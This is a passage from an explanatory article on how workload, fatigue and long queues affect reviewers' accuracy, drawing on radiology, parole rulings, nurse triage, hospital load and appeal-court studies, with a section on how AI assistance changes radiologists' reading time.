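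Ivanovic's group largely avoided this problem in another study of the same hospital's records. They compared 564 scans that had errors with 1,019 that did not, matched by radiologist and type of scan. Because they sampled scans instead of shifts, busy shifts had more chances to appear in both groups. The scans with errors came from shifts averaging 50.0 scans, and the others from shifts averaging 45.4. The gap was under 5 scans instead of more than 12, but it remained statistically significant after they adjusted for reading time, weekend work, the setting and whether a trainee took part.

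The 2024 study also avoids the problem, because it divides the number of errors by the number of scans. It uses 643 errors recorded from 2014 to 2020, 92% of which the reviewers judged clinically significant.

| Scans read in the shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The last figure is unreliable because few shifts were that busy. When shifts were grouped differently, those with 19 scans or fewer had a rate of 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans. Ivanovic and colleagues describe the rate at 67 to 90 scans as 226% higher than this, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. They also write that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut errors by 57%, but by their figures the cut would be 43%, from 2.36 to 1.34.

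Even 43% would be a large gain if low volume caused the low error rate. But the researchers chose the cutoffs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences, and they did not adjust for shift length or scan complexity. Their proposed limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift is also stricter than Japan's guideline of up to four examinations an hour, which would allow 36 in a nine-hour day.

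### Less time, longer hours or harder scans

A busy shift can raise the risk of error on each scan by leaving less time for it, by tiring the radiologist over a longer day or by bringing in harder cases. At Ivanovic's hospital, weekday evening shifts lasted six hours and weekend shifts up to twelve. A radiologist who reads 72 scans in twelve hours has the same ten minutes per scan as one who reads 36 in six, so volume alone doesn't show how rushed they were.

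Long hours and night work seem to increase errors even at a slower pace. In 2020, Mayo Clinic researchers reported error rates for CT scans of 2% by day and 3% at night. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* gives rates of 1.1% in the morning, 2.6% in the afternoon, 2.5% in the evening and 3.7% after midnight. Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* reports that the radiologists had a lighter workload at night. Hurry is therefore unlikely to explain the higher night rate, although night-time patients may have been harder to diagnose.

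Hanna and colleagues found that errors peaked between the 10th and 12th hours of a shift. Calculating the risk per scan would also require knowing how many scans radiologists read in each hour. A smaller study of trainees, which *Fatigue in radiology* (2019) summarises, found that the rate of major discrepancies rose from 1% earlier in long shifts to 2% in the last two hours.

By contrast, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) found that supervisors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports at night, although the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists at that hospital read about 20 reports an hour at night instead of 26 and had at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Either the slower pace or the rest could have offset the effects of night work.

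Slow reading can appear to cause errors when difficult scans are the reason for both. In the matched study by Ivanovic's group, scans with errors took an average of 16.3 minutes to read, and scans without errors took 14.8. Radiologists probably spent longer on the difficult scans and still got more of them wrong, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. The researchers measured reading time as the gap since the previous report, so it includes phone calls and other interruptions.

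*Computed tomographic colonography* (2019) found that a scan's place in the day's reading order made a difference at both centres studied. One limitation given in the paper is that radiologists may have read urgent scans first, in which case the early scans would have contained more disease.

Patel and colleagues provide the best hint that speed itself causes misses in ordinary work. Radiologists read 6.0 cases an hour on shifts when they missed something and 5.0 on shifts when they misinterpreted something they had seen. The two kinds of shift were about equally long (7.3 and 7.6 hours), so hours worked don't explain the difference, but the type of scan might. Errors were more often misses on CT scans than on MRI scans, and an MRI examination has more sets of images to read, so a shift with many CT scans would tend to have both a faster pace and more misses. The study also included no correctly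 read scans for comparison, so it cannot show how much speed raises the risk of a miss.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Stefan Lazic, a London radiologist, compared scans on which a reader missed an abnormality with similar scans the same reader interpreted correctly at about the same time of day. Readers spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans when they missed an abnormality and 25.0 minutes when they did not. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

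This is a fairer comparison than most, but with only 27 CT misses, the true difference could be more than eight minutes in either direction. The design also can't rule out that rushing contributed to the misses. If the missed abnormalities were in harder scans, 25.8 minutes may have been too little time for them, even though it was normal for scans of that type.

A Dutch team led by Ömer Kasalak compared each radiologist's workload with that person's own daily average. Radiologists' workload averaged 121% of normal on the days they made the 49 CT errors studied, as Allegretto (2023) reports in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*. Errors didn't increase towards the end of the day, and in 15 of the 49 cases the radiologist had a lighter day than usual. This comparison removes differences between radiologists, but busy days still have more scans on which to make a mistake.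 If a radiologist's daily workload had a standard deviation of 46% of the average, the 121% figure would arise even if every scan carried the same risk of error.

*Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (2024) examined radiographers, the staff who take the images and, at some hospitals, give a first opinion on them. The average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, but accuracy did not differ significantly. The analysis used 24 hourly averages, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

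Muroff and Berlin reviewed the arguments and evidence on speed and accuracy and found that many studies used few radiologists and few scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*. The studies that found no clear effect were small in this way, as was Sokolovskaya's experiment, but they don't contradict hers because none of them made radiologists read at twice their normal speed.

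### Why a high yearly volume can go with better accuracy

Radiologists who read more mammograms in a year often do better. In 2011, Buist and colleagues found that high-volume readers of screening mammograms raised fewer false alarms than low-volume readers and caught a similar share of cancers. According to Imaging Technology News' *Higher volume reduces false positives screening mammography*, radiologists who read very few diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a suspected problem, did worse even if they read many screening ones.

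AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* reports on a study which found that radiologists who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year improved over their careers, while those who read fewer than 1,000 got worse. More practice may not help indefinitely, however. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* reports that Norwegian screening data suggest an optimal range of yearly volume.

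These results are consistent with the evidence that hurry causes errors, because a radiologist can read many mammograms a year without rushing. Reading 5,000 mammograms over 220 working days means reading about 23 a day, which takes about half an hour at 80 seconds each. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from practice, since skilled radiologists may choose to read more mammograms, or their employers may assign them more.

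### What AI assistance does to reading time

In recent experiments, AI assistance usually made reading faster, but the time saved depended on the task and the reader. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026) had six radiologists look for liver lesions on CT scans. When they had to report every lesion, AI cut the median reading time from 38 to 30 seconds. When they had to report only suspected cancer spread, the median fell only from 18 to 17 seconds. However, they caught 66.8% of the cancerous lesions with AI, compared with 62.5% without it, with no clear change in false alarms.

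In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, AI saved junior trainees about 20 seconds per mammogram and senior doctors about 10. It saved more time on mammograms without cancer (18 seconds) than on those with it (11 seconds). This would be useful in screening, where almost all mammograms are free of cancer, provided readers keep checking the ones the AI has passed.

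In other studies, AI sped up reading without clearly improving accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), it halved the median reading time from 6 to 3 seconds, although two of the six readers hardly sped up. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system* (2026), AI saved four radiologists 19.5% of their time on mammograms. Neither study found a significant change in accuracy, but four or six readers are too few to rule one out. AI doesn't always save time. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of research on prostate MRI, lists one study in which reading time fell from 170 to 66 seconds and another in which it rose from 4.0 to 4.7 minutes.

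Experiments like these measure a reader's pace on a fixed set of scans. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead studies 117,063 scans from a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. When the software finds a likely clot, it moves the scan to the top of the worklist and alerts the radiologist.

The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis barely changed, from 3.57 hours before the AI to 3.72 hours after. For patients with a clot it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours, even though the software was supposed to move their scans up the queue. The reordering could rarely help, because the typical radiologist opened the scan before nearly every alert arrived. These times include waiting, so they cannot show whether reading became faster.

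After the AI was introduced, the number of these scans that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, which is still a small part of a radiologist's work. The number of radiologists reading them fell from 309 to 187. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the rise in scans per radiologist may reflect higher productivity, but they acknowledge that staffing changes could explain it and leave causal estimates to later work.

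The effect on missed clots is unknown because the study had no independent second reading to show which diagnoses were right. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the AI was introduced, and death rates were roughly the same. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right or stopped checking it as carefully.

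Radiologists may use any time that AI saves to shorten the queue instead of reading more carefully. The time patients wait for a radiology report rose by 110% over ten years, mostly in 2022 and 2023, according to research that Hall (2026) cites in *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology*.

Some hospitals may let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), a British paper, warns that this would leave radiologists with a harder mix of cases and could shift their sense of what normal looks like. It suggests keeping some normal X-rays in radiologists' worklist.

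Radiologists also need more time per scan when the mix is harder. Suppose 100 X-rays include 60 normal ones that take half a minute each and 40 abnormal ones that take two minutes each. The average is 1.1 minutes. If AI removes the normal ones, the average rises to two minutes, so a manager who kept the old target of 1.1 minutes per X-ray would give radiologists about half the time they need.

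## Decision fatigue, time of day and the Israeli parole study

Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions in a row shifts later ones towards the easier option. It is distinct from time pressure, which limits how long a reviewer can spend on each decision. If a moderator spends 15 seconds on every post all day but removes fewer in the last hour, and the posts are no different, time pressure does not explain the drop.

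Fatigue and time pressure are hard to tell apart in most queues, because a busy shift brings more decisions and less time for each. Tiredness, like a long queue, might push reviewers towards the decision that takes the least effort, because each minute of thought feels harder. The most famous evidence for fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings, where cases took about six minutes each and the judges stopped twice a day to eat.

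### 1,112 parole rulings

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker and decided 14 to 35 cases a day. Most of the prisoners (78%) wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in the terms of their parole or imprisonment. A morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions.

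The judges ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and for almost none at the end. After each meal the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges and made them more likely to keep the status quo by refusing. Refusing also took less work. An unfavourable ruling took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for a favourable one, and its written verdict was about half as long.

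When the researchers included both the number of earlier cases and the minutes since the break in the same analysis, only the number of cases mattered. This suggests that the effect came from making decisions and not just from the passing of time, but the two measures were too closely related for this to be strong evidence.

Two details make the result less stark than it sounds. First, 48% of the "rejections" were postponements, usually for about a month, so about 31% of all rulings were postponements and 33% were final refusals. Second, few sessions were long enough to reach the latest positions, where the rate was near zero. According to the study's supplement, the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when the plot includes only 80% of the cases in each session.

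Even 45 points would be a very large effect for something that should not matter. Yet in a survey, 15 of 16 parole board members thought the order of cases made no difference. The study by Danziger and colleagues has more than 1,000 citations in Scopus, a database of academic papers.

### The order of the cases

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of cases was not random. Lawyers, a parole judge, and court and prison staff told them in interviews that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. They won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had a lawyer.

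If prisoners with lawyers were heard first, the success rate would fall even if judges did not tire, but by less than Danziger and colleagues reported. If every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one did not, the rate would fall from 35% to 15%.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they adjusted for whether prisoners had lawyers. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner later pointed out that they had not said whether the trend was as steep as before. Adjusting for recorded facts also can't remove the influence of unrecorded ones, such as how well a prisoner had prepared.

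### Judges who avoid starting long cases

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that judges who never tire could produce much of the same pattern. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling. As in the real data, favourable rulings took longer on average. The simulated judge worked in sessions of up to an hour and postponed any case that would overrun the session until after the break.

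Suppose five minutes remain. Only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Among the cases the judge could still start, the favourable share is therefore:

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The favourable rate falls from 36% to 13% even though the judge decides every case correctly. The long cases that didn't fit before the break come first in the next session, which raises the rate again.

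This explanation requires the judge, or someone on the staff, to guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges saw nothing of a case in advance, but Glöckner replies that the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might have been enough. Without any such guess, his simulation showed no slope until he made neighbouring rulings slightly alike and, as in the original graph, left out the last 5% of cases in each session. The slope was then about 15 points. Cases that overrun the session are more likely to be favourable, so leaving out the last cases removes too many favourable rulings.

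Glöckner estimated that his mechanism could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. However, his simulated sessions began with a favourable rate of about 45%, rather than the observed 65%, and the mechanism doesn't readily explain why the first case of the morning does so well unless judges carried long cases over from the day before. He could not test the idea on the original records because the people who supplied them did not let the researchers share them.

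### New records from the same setting

Two of the original researchers later helped collect new records. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, excluding postponed cases. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. After adjustment for the prisoners' records and other factors, each later place in the order lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The tenth prisoner would therefore be about 12 percentage points less likely to get parole than the first.

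Differences in legal representation explain little of this. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two, representation would account for a gap of only about 3 points in parole rates between the first three prisoners and the rest.

Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation by checking whether cases late in a session were shorter, as they should be if judges put off long ones. They found no sign of this, but their estimate is so imprecise that a case ten places later could have been almost three minutes shorter, which is more than the typical difference in length between favourable and unfavourable rulings. Their test of removing the last three cases of every session is more convincing, because Glöckner's mechanism works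 mainly on the last cases before a break. The fall in favourable rulings became smaller but did not disappear.

The same work contains a reason for doubt unrelated to judges' breaks. Prisoners who appeared later were also more likely to return to prison after their release, by about 0.9 percentage points for each place in the order. Meier and colleagues conclude that refusing parole makes people more likely to reoffend. They estimate that if 100 borderline prisoners were refused parole, about 64 more of them would return to prison. That estimate is surprisingly large, since the raw return rates were 37% for paroled prisoners and 50% for those who served their full terms.

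Riskier prisoners may simply have tended to come later. Judges would then have been right to refuse more of them, and more of them would have reoffended. Meier and colleagues checked twelve characteristics and found that eleven did not vary with a prisoner's place in the order. They calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter over three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the fall. But the records left out what happened at the hearings and some of the factors judges are legally required to consider, such as pending charges.

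We can be fairly confident that prisoners who appeared late in a session did worse, since this holds in two sets of records. The fall was probably much smaller than the famous graph suggests, and part of it came from how the court ordered its cases. It is unclear whether tired judges caused the rest. Danziger and colleagues never measured tiredness, and every break included food, so hunger or mood could have been the cause. The pattern may not extend to other courts. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges were less likely to grant the earlier claims of the day.

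### Ego depletion

The theory behind the parole study is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use and recovers with rest or food. Making choices is supposed to use up some of that supply, which leaves people more inclined to accept the default.

In 2016, Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis published a test with over 2,100 participants, in which 23 laboratories followed the same plan, fixed in advance. Glöckner reports that the effect was d = 0.04, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. According to Risely's article on decision fatigue, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.15, so the result is compatible with no effect.

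The fall in favourable rulings in the parole study, from 65% to about 5%, is equivalent to a d of 1.96. By the same conversion, a d of 0.04 would lower the rate from 65% to about 63%, and a d of 0.15 would lower it to about 59%. Real work might tire people more than a laboratory task does, as Glöckner concedes. But the parole judges took their breaks after an average of 8 cases in the first session and 11 in the second, or roughly 50 to 70 minutes of deliberation. It would be surprising if experienced judges wore out so completely in about an hour.

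People may still tire of making decisions even though this theory failed. Many psychologists now think people weigh mental effort against its benefits. On this view, a tired reviewer is less willing to think hard but still can, and may do so when the stakes are high. This predicts a smaller and less regular effect than a theory in which decisions use up a limited supply of mental energy.

### Prescriptions, operations and helpline calls

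Researchers have also looked for decision fatigue in medicine, where doctors and nurses make many similar decisions in a day. In 2014, Linder and colleagues reported that clinicians prescribed antibiotics more often to patients they saw later in the day. Persson and colleagues found that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

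*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 medical helpline. The longer a nurse had gone without a break, the more likely they were to choose the most cautious option, which was to refer the caller to another health professional the same day.

Researchers interpret all three results as a drift towards the easier option, but the easier option is different each time. Tired clinicians supposedly prescribe more antibiotics, recommend fewer operations and refer more callers. Each interpretation is plausible. For example, writing a prescription can be quicker than explaining why a patient doesn't need one. But someone could also have attributed the opposite results to fatigue.

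The antibiotic result might also reflect hurry. Clinics often run late by the end of the day, and a doctor who is behind schedule has less time for each patient, even if the doctor isn't tired. Evening patients may also differ from morning patients.

### The Swedish nurses

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems. They used records of 231,076 calls involving 174 nurses at 1177, a Swedish telephone service that advises callers on how soon they need care. The nurses rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale, from "wait" to "immediately".

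Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They developed their methods on an earlier set of 203,100 calls. A journal then accepted their plan in May 2024, before they had access to the new records.

Such preregistration matters because a large set of records offers many ways to look for fatigue. If researchers try ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10). The Swedish calls, for example, were slightly longer just before a break than just after it, but slightly shorter at the end of the morning shift than at the start of the afternoon one. Either result alone could be attributed to fatigue, the first by saying that tired nurses think more slowly and the second by saying that they cut corners. Andersson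 and colleagues had said in advance that they could not predict whether fatigue would lengthen or shorten calls, and treated these results as exploratory.

The share of calls that nurses gave the highest rating rose from 14.8% at about 8 in the morning to 19.3% at about 6 in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. Decision fatigue may not explain this rise, because ordinary clinics close in the evening and people who ring at midnight may well be sicker. Fresh nurses might have given the same ratings.

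The researchers therefore compared nurses working at the same hour. On weekday afternoons, some nurses were near the end of a morning shift and had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken 26 calls, while others had started about half an hour earlier and taken four. Calls went to whichever nurse was next in line, so both groups spoke to the same mix of callers. The researchers also compared the same nurses just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, during periods when calls came in quick succession.

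Only a small share of the calls fitted these comparisons. The table shows how the more tired nurses differed from the fresher ones, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Calls rated | Urgency, in standard deviations | Odds of choosing the usual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 9,648 | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | +7% (−6% to +20%) |
| Before a break against after it | 3,794 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | −9% (−23% to +6%) |

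Andersson and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence for decision fatigue. They calculated that each result was over 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted. This overstates the case for no effect, because their calculation allowed for effects of 10 points or more on a scale from 0 to 4, and almost any real result would look like no effect by comparison. If one instead assumes effects of about the size the study was designed to detect (0.2 standard deviations), the shift comparison fits a small effect about as well as none.

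The intervals are a better guide. At the upper limit of 0.10 standard deviations, nurses would rate about one call in seven a level higher at the end of a shift. So the shift could have a small effect but not a large one. The comparison around breaks matches the Scottish study more closely, and its estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

Tiredness may affect ratings less on the Swedish helpline than on the Scottish one, because software guides the Swedish nurses through each caller's symptoms. The researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and some of those gaps may have been paperwork. Still, the Swedish comparison deserves more weight than the Scottish one, because a Scottish nurse who has gone a long time without a break may be working at a busy hour, when the callers are different too.

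None of these studies shows which decisions were wrong. A tired nurse could rate some calls too high and others too low without changing the average, so the Swedish study is a much better test for a shifted threshold than for lost sensitivity.

### The 2025 review

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched eight databases, following a plan they had registered in advance. They define decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. Two of the four reviewers, Powell and Allan, had also worked on the Scottish study.

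Registering a review makes it harder to pick studies for their results, but it can't correct flaws in the studies. Andersson and colleagues note that most research on decision fatigue looks back at existing records without a registered plan. If twenty such studies compare morning patients with evening ones, and evening patients are sicker, all twenty could find the same false effect. The number of studies in favour is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, and one comparison with near-random assignment can reasonably outweigh many without it.

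### Breaks and long shifts

Managers have little reason to expect reviewers' decisions to get much worse just before lunch, or to save important cases for the hour after it. But the Swedish results don't show that breaks are unnecessary, because the nurses already had a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks per shift, and nobody tested what would happen without them. People also need rest for reasons other than making accurate decisions.

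If the queue is fixed, breaks leave less time for each item. An extra 15 minutes of breaks takes up about 4% of a 360-minute reviewing day, so a reviewer who had 3 minutes per item would have about 7 seconds less for each. The loss is small, but a manager who adds breaks without lowering the quota relieves some fatigue and adds some time pressure.

The case for limiting very long shifts depends on other evidence. The Swedish comparison covers daytime work after about six and a half hours, not the twelfth hour or the middle of the night, when radiologists seem to make more mistakes. People approving AI agents' actions can also get worse at detecting problems over a session. In both cases people fail to notice something, and noticing may be more sensitive to tiredness than choosing between two familiar options.

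Managers can remove one source of unfairness by putting similar items in random order, even while the effect of fatigue is still disputed. If late decisions are harsher, the harm will at least not always fall on the same people, such as prisoners without a lawyer.

Random order also lets a manager test for fatigue in the queue itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 65% to 60%, the manager would need about 1,470 decisions from the first halves of sessions and as many from the second halves. A team that decides 600 items a day would make enough decisions in a week, although differences between reviewers could raise the number needed. The manager should choose the measure before looking at the results, keep the time per item the same in both halves, and plant or audit some items in each half to compare accuracy.

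## Long queues: working faster and picking easy items

People often work faster when they can see a long queue, even without a quota or deadline. They may also start taking the easy items first. Either response keeps the queue moving and can hide a shortage of reviewers from their managers.

### How speeding up hides a shortage

Ordinary queueing models treat the time per item as fixed. If arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog grows, and a manager can see that the team needs more people. If reviewers speed up instead, the manager may notice the shortage late or not at all.

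Suppose a proper review takes 6 minutes, 4 to read the item and 2 to check it against a second record. A reviewer with 360 minutes a day can handle 60 items. If arrivals rise to 80 and the reviewer keeps to 6 minutes, the backlog grows by 20 items a day and reaches 100 after a five-day week. But the reviewer can also clear all 80 by skipping the second check on 60 of them:

20 × 6 + 60 × 4 = 360 minutes

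Output has risen by a third and waits are unchanged, but three quarters of the items have gone without a check. The average time is now 4.5 minutes per item. A manager who plans staffing around that average will conclude that one reviewer is enough, although doing the job properly would take 480 minutes a day.

The reviewer can keep this up until arrivals reach 90 a day, when no item gets the second check. A backlog appears only then, when arrivals are already 50% above what the reviewer can properly handle.

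Speeding up can still be sensible. In mathematical models that balance the drawbacks of waiting against those of faster work, the best speed never falls as the queue gets longer, because working faster shortens more people's waits. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (KC and Terwiesch, 2009) tested whether people behave this way in two very different jobs at a large US teaching hospital.

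### Moving patients and recovering from heart surgery

One of the jobs KC and Terwiesch studied was moving patients around a hospital. They measured load as the share of transport workers who were busy, and timed 17,000 trips, which took about 13 minutes on average. When load rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time. Workers can skip little when pushing a bed from one ward to another, so they were presumably moving faster.

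The workers could not fully sustain the faster pace. If load stayed 10 percentage points above the expected level for four hours, trips became 0.9% longer, which cancels nearly half of the speed-up from the extra load. Both effects are small and imprecise. The hospital kept no record of mistakes such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so nobody knows whether hurried trips went wrong more often.

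The other job was caring for heart and chest surgery patients. The 2,740 patients treated from 2003 to 2006 stayed 13 days on average. Load here was the share of the unit's beds in use. A 10% rise in load was associated with stays about 20% shorter, a difference of over two days. US hospitals usually receive a fixed payment per case, so a full unit has a financial reason to free up beds.

This gain also faded when the load stayed high. Each 1% of extra load that lasted a week added nearly 6 hours to later patients' stays, so a week at 10% above normal would add back roughly the two days saved. When KC and Terwiesch left past overwork out of the analysis, a 10% rise in load shortened stays by only about 5%, or 0.7 days, which is probably closer to the hospital's net gain.

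Patients who arrived after an overworked week were also more likely to die in hospital. When load had been 10 percentage points above normal, the death rate rose by about 2.2 percentage points, from 6.8% to 9%. The abstract describes this as a 2% increase, but the formula behind it gives percentage points. The true rise could plausibly be less than half a percentage point or more than five. KC and Terwiesch adjusted for 19 medical risk factors, but busy weeks may differ from quiet ones in ways the records don't capture.

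Load during the patient's own stay had no clear effect on deaths, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out harm. Discharging someone a day early raised the odds of death in the next 30 days by 14%. Since fewer than 1% of discharged patients died in that period, this is less than one extra death per 1,000 patients.

Although neither job involves a review queue, the results suggest that a team that copes well with one busy day may not cope with a busy month, and that a trial of a few days would overstate how fast people can work.

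### When there is nothing left to cut

In the worked example, the reviewer runs out of checks to skip at 90 items a day. Hospitals may have a similar limit. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2012), in *Stress on the Ward*, argue that a hospital can absorb more patients until it runs out of slack and emergency measures. After that, staff have to ration care, and stress makes them more prone to error.

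One study covered 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, treated in 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Deaths rose sharply once a department's occupancy passed 92.5%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2014). Becker's Hospital Review's *The Tipping Point* reports that 17% of the patients experienced such crowding in their first week, and that it accounted for one in seven deaths among them. Crowding therefore raised their death rate by about 17%, from six deaths to seven.

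The existence of a tipping point is more useful to other organisations than the figure of 92.5%. The researchers estimated that figure from the records of these particular hospitals, and it measures how full the beds were, which is different from how busy the staff were. A review team's tipping point would depend on how many optional steps its work contains.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that as hospital occupancy rises, patients' stays first lengthen, then shorten, and finally lengthen again when staff can no longer make up for the load by working harder. It estimates that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals studied up to $138 million over 23 months.

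Staff under pressure can also save time on steps that don't hold up the patient, such as paperwork. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied the trauma department of a large city hospital. When doctors had heavier workloads, fewer of their patients received the "high-severity" status that brings a higher payment, so the hospital earned less per patient. The patients were presumably no healthier. A likely explanation is that busy doctors wrote less complete records, which a hospital that tracked only waiting times would not notice.

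### Appeal courts that overturned fewer decisions

The best evidence on how a long queue affects the decisions themselves comes from courts. In 2002, the US immigration agency began clearing its backlog by letting a single member of its appeals board decide most cases, often without written reasons. Tens of thousands of people then appealed to the federal courts, mostly to two regional appeals courts, the Second Circuit (which covers New York) and the Ninth Circuit (which covers the West Coast). Total caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40%, while caseloads in the other circuits changed little.

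Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used this surge in immigration appeals as a natural experiment. The immigration appeals had themselves changed, so Huang studied unrelated civil cases, such as contract and copyright disputes. Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned or sent back at least part of the lower court's decision in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth did so in about 13%. Three years into the surge, the rate had fallen by about 4 percentage points in each, so about a third of the appeals that would once have succeeded were now failing. The rate stayed roughly level in the other circuits.

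An earlier staffing crisis supports this interpretation. By spring 1998, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen seats were vacant. Its reversals fell as the vacancies built up and recovered once the Senate filled four of them. A change in the court's politics can't easily explain both the fall and the recovery. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees and President Clinton chose all the new ones, so the court became more Democratic during both periods.

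Huang also checked whether weaker civil cases were reaching the two courts. The number of civil appeals changed smoothly, as it did elsewhere, and the fall in reversals remained after he excluded cases involving people without lawyers or the federal government. Still, only two circuits received the surge in appeals, and the records contain little detail about each case.

The fall fits the earlier model, in which reviewers drift towards the decision that takes the least effort. Upholding a ruling can take a few lines, but overturning one usually requires a researched opinion, and Huang cites a judge who warned that this makes upholding tempting when time is short. Huang also offers a more favourable explanation, that a court without time to study a case might make more mistakes by overruling the trial judge, who did have time, than by deferring. The data can't settle which explanation is right,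 because they don't show which rulings were correct.

Either way, the study shows another weakness of reversal rates as a measure of error. Anyone tracking them in these two circuits would have thought trial judges were improving, when more likely the appeal judges were busier. Appellants don't seem to have noticed the change either, since they kept filing at much the same rate.

### What Israeli judges did with more time

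The Israeli study by Engel and Weinshall, cited earlier as evidence of drift, shows which steps judges restore when their workload falls. The new registrars cut the number of civil cases per judge by 12% in one district and 16% in the other. Engel and Weinshall randomly sampled about 2,000 small claims that courts resolved in 2011 or 2014, excluding those the new registrars had decided. Small claims are minor disputes in which people generally appear without lawyers.

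| | Districts with new staff, 2011 | Same districts, 2014 | Other districts, 2011 | Other districts, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Summary judgment | 16% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Settled | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Judge wrote the ruling in chambers | 46% | 66% | 52% | 54% |
| Average length of ruling, in pages | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
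| Plaintiff won everything claimed | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

The changes in witnesses and settlements did not hold up in every statistical test, but the others did. Cases did not finish noticeably sooner.

The effects are surprisingly large. The share of claims decided on the merits doubled, although 12 to 16% fewer cases gives a judge only about 14 to 19% more time for each. Small claims made up only about 14% of civil filings, so judges could have doubled the time they spent on each one by giving small claims most of the freed hours. Some other change in those two districts could also explain the result.

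The share of plaintiffs who won everything rose, but the share who won at least something did not clearly change. Overloaded judges in these courts may therefore lean towards compromise more than outright refusal, perhaps because a settlement needs no ruling on who is right. The accuracy of the rulings is unknown, since only two of the sampled cases went to appeal.

In the American and Israeli studies, as with the disability judges who took on a retired colleague's cases, people who asked a court to change something did worse when judges had more work. None of these judges was responding to a new quota.

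### Taking the easy items first

A reviewer can also respond to a long queue by changing the order of the work. The Indian moderators described at the start did this when they left complex posts outstanding. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, measured the same habit among emergency doctors, using two years of records from one US hospital that covered over 90,000 visits. The doctors chose their next patient from a shared list, and the records show who was on the list at the time.

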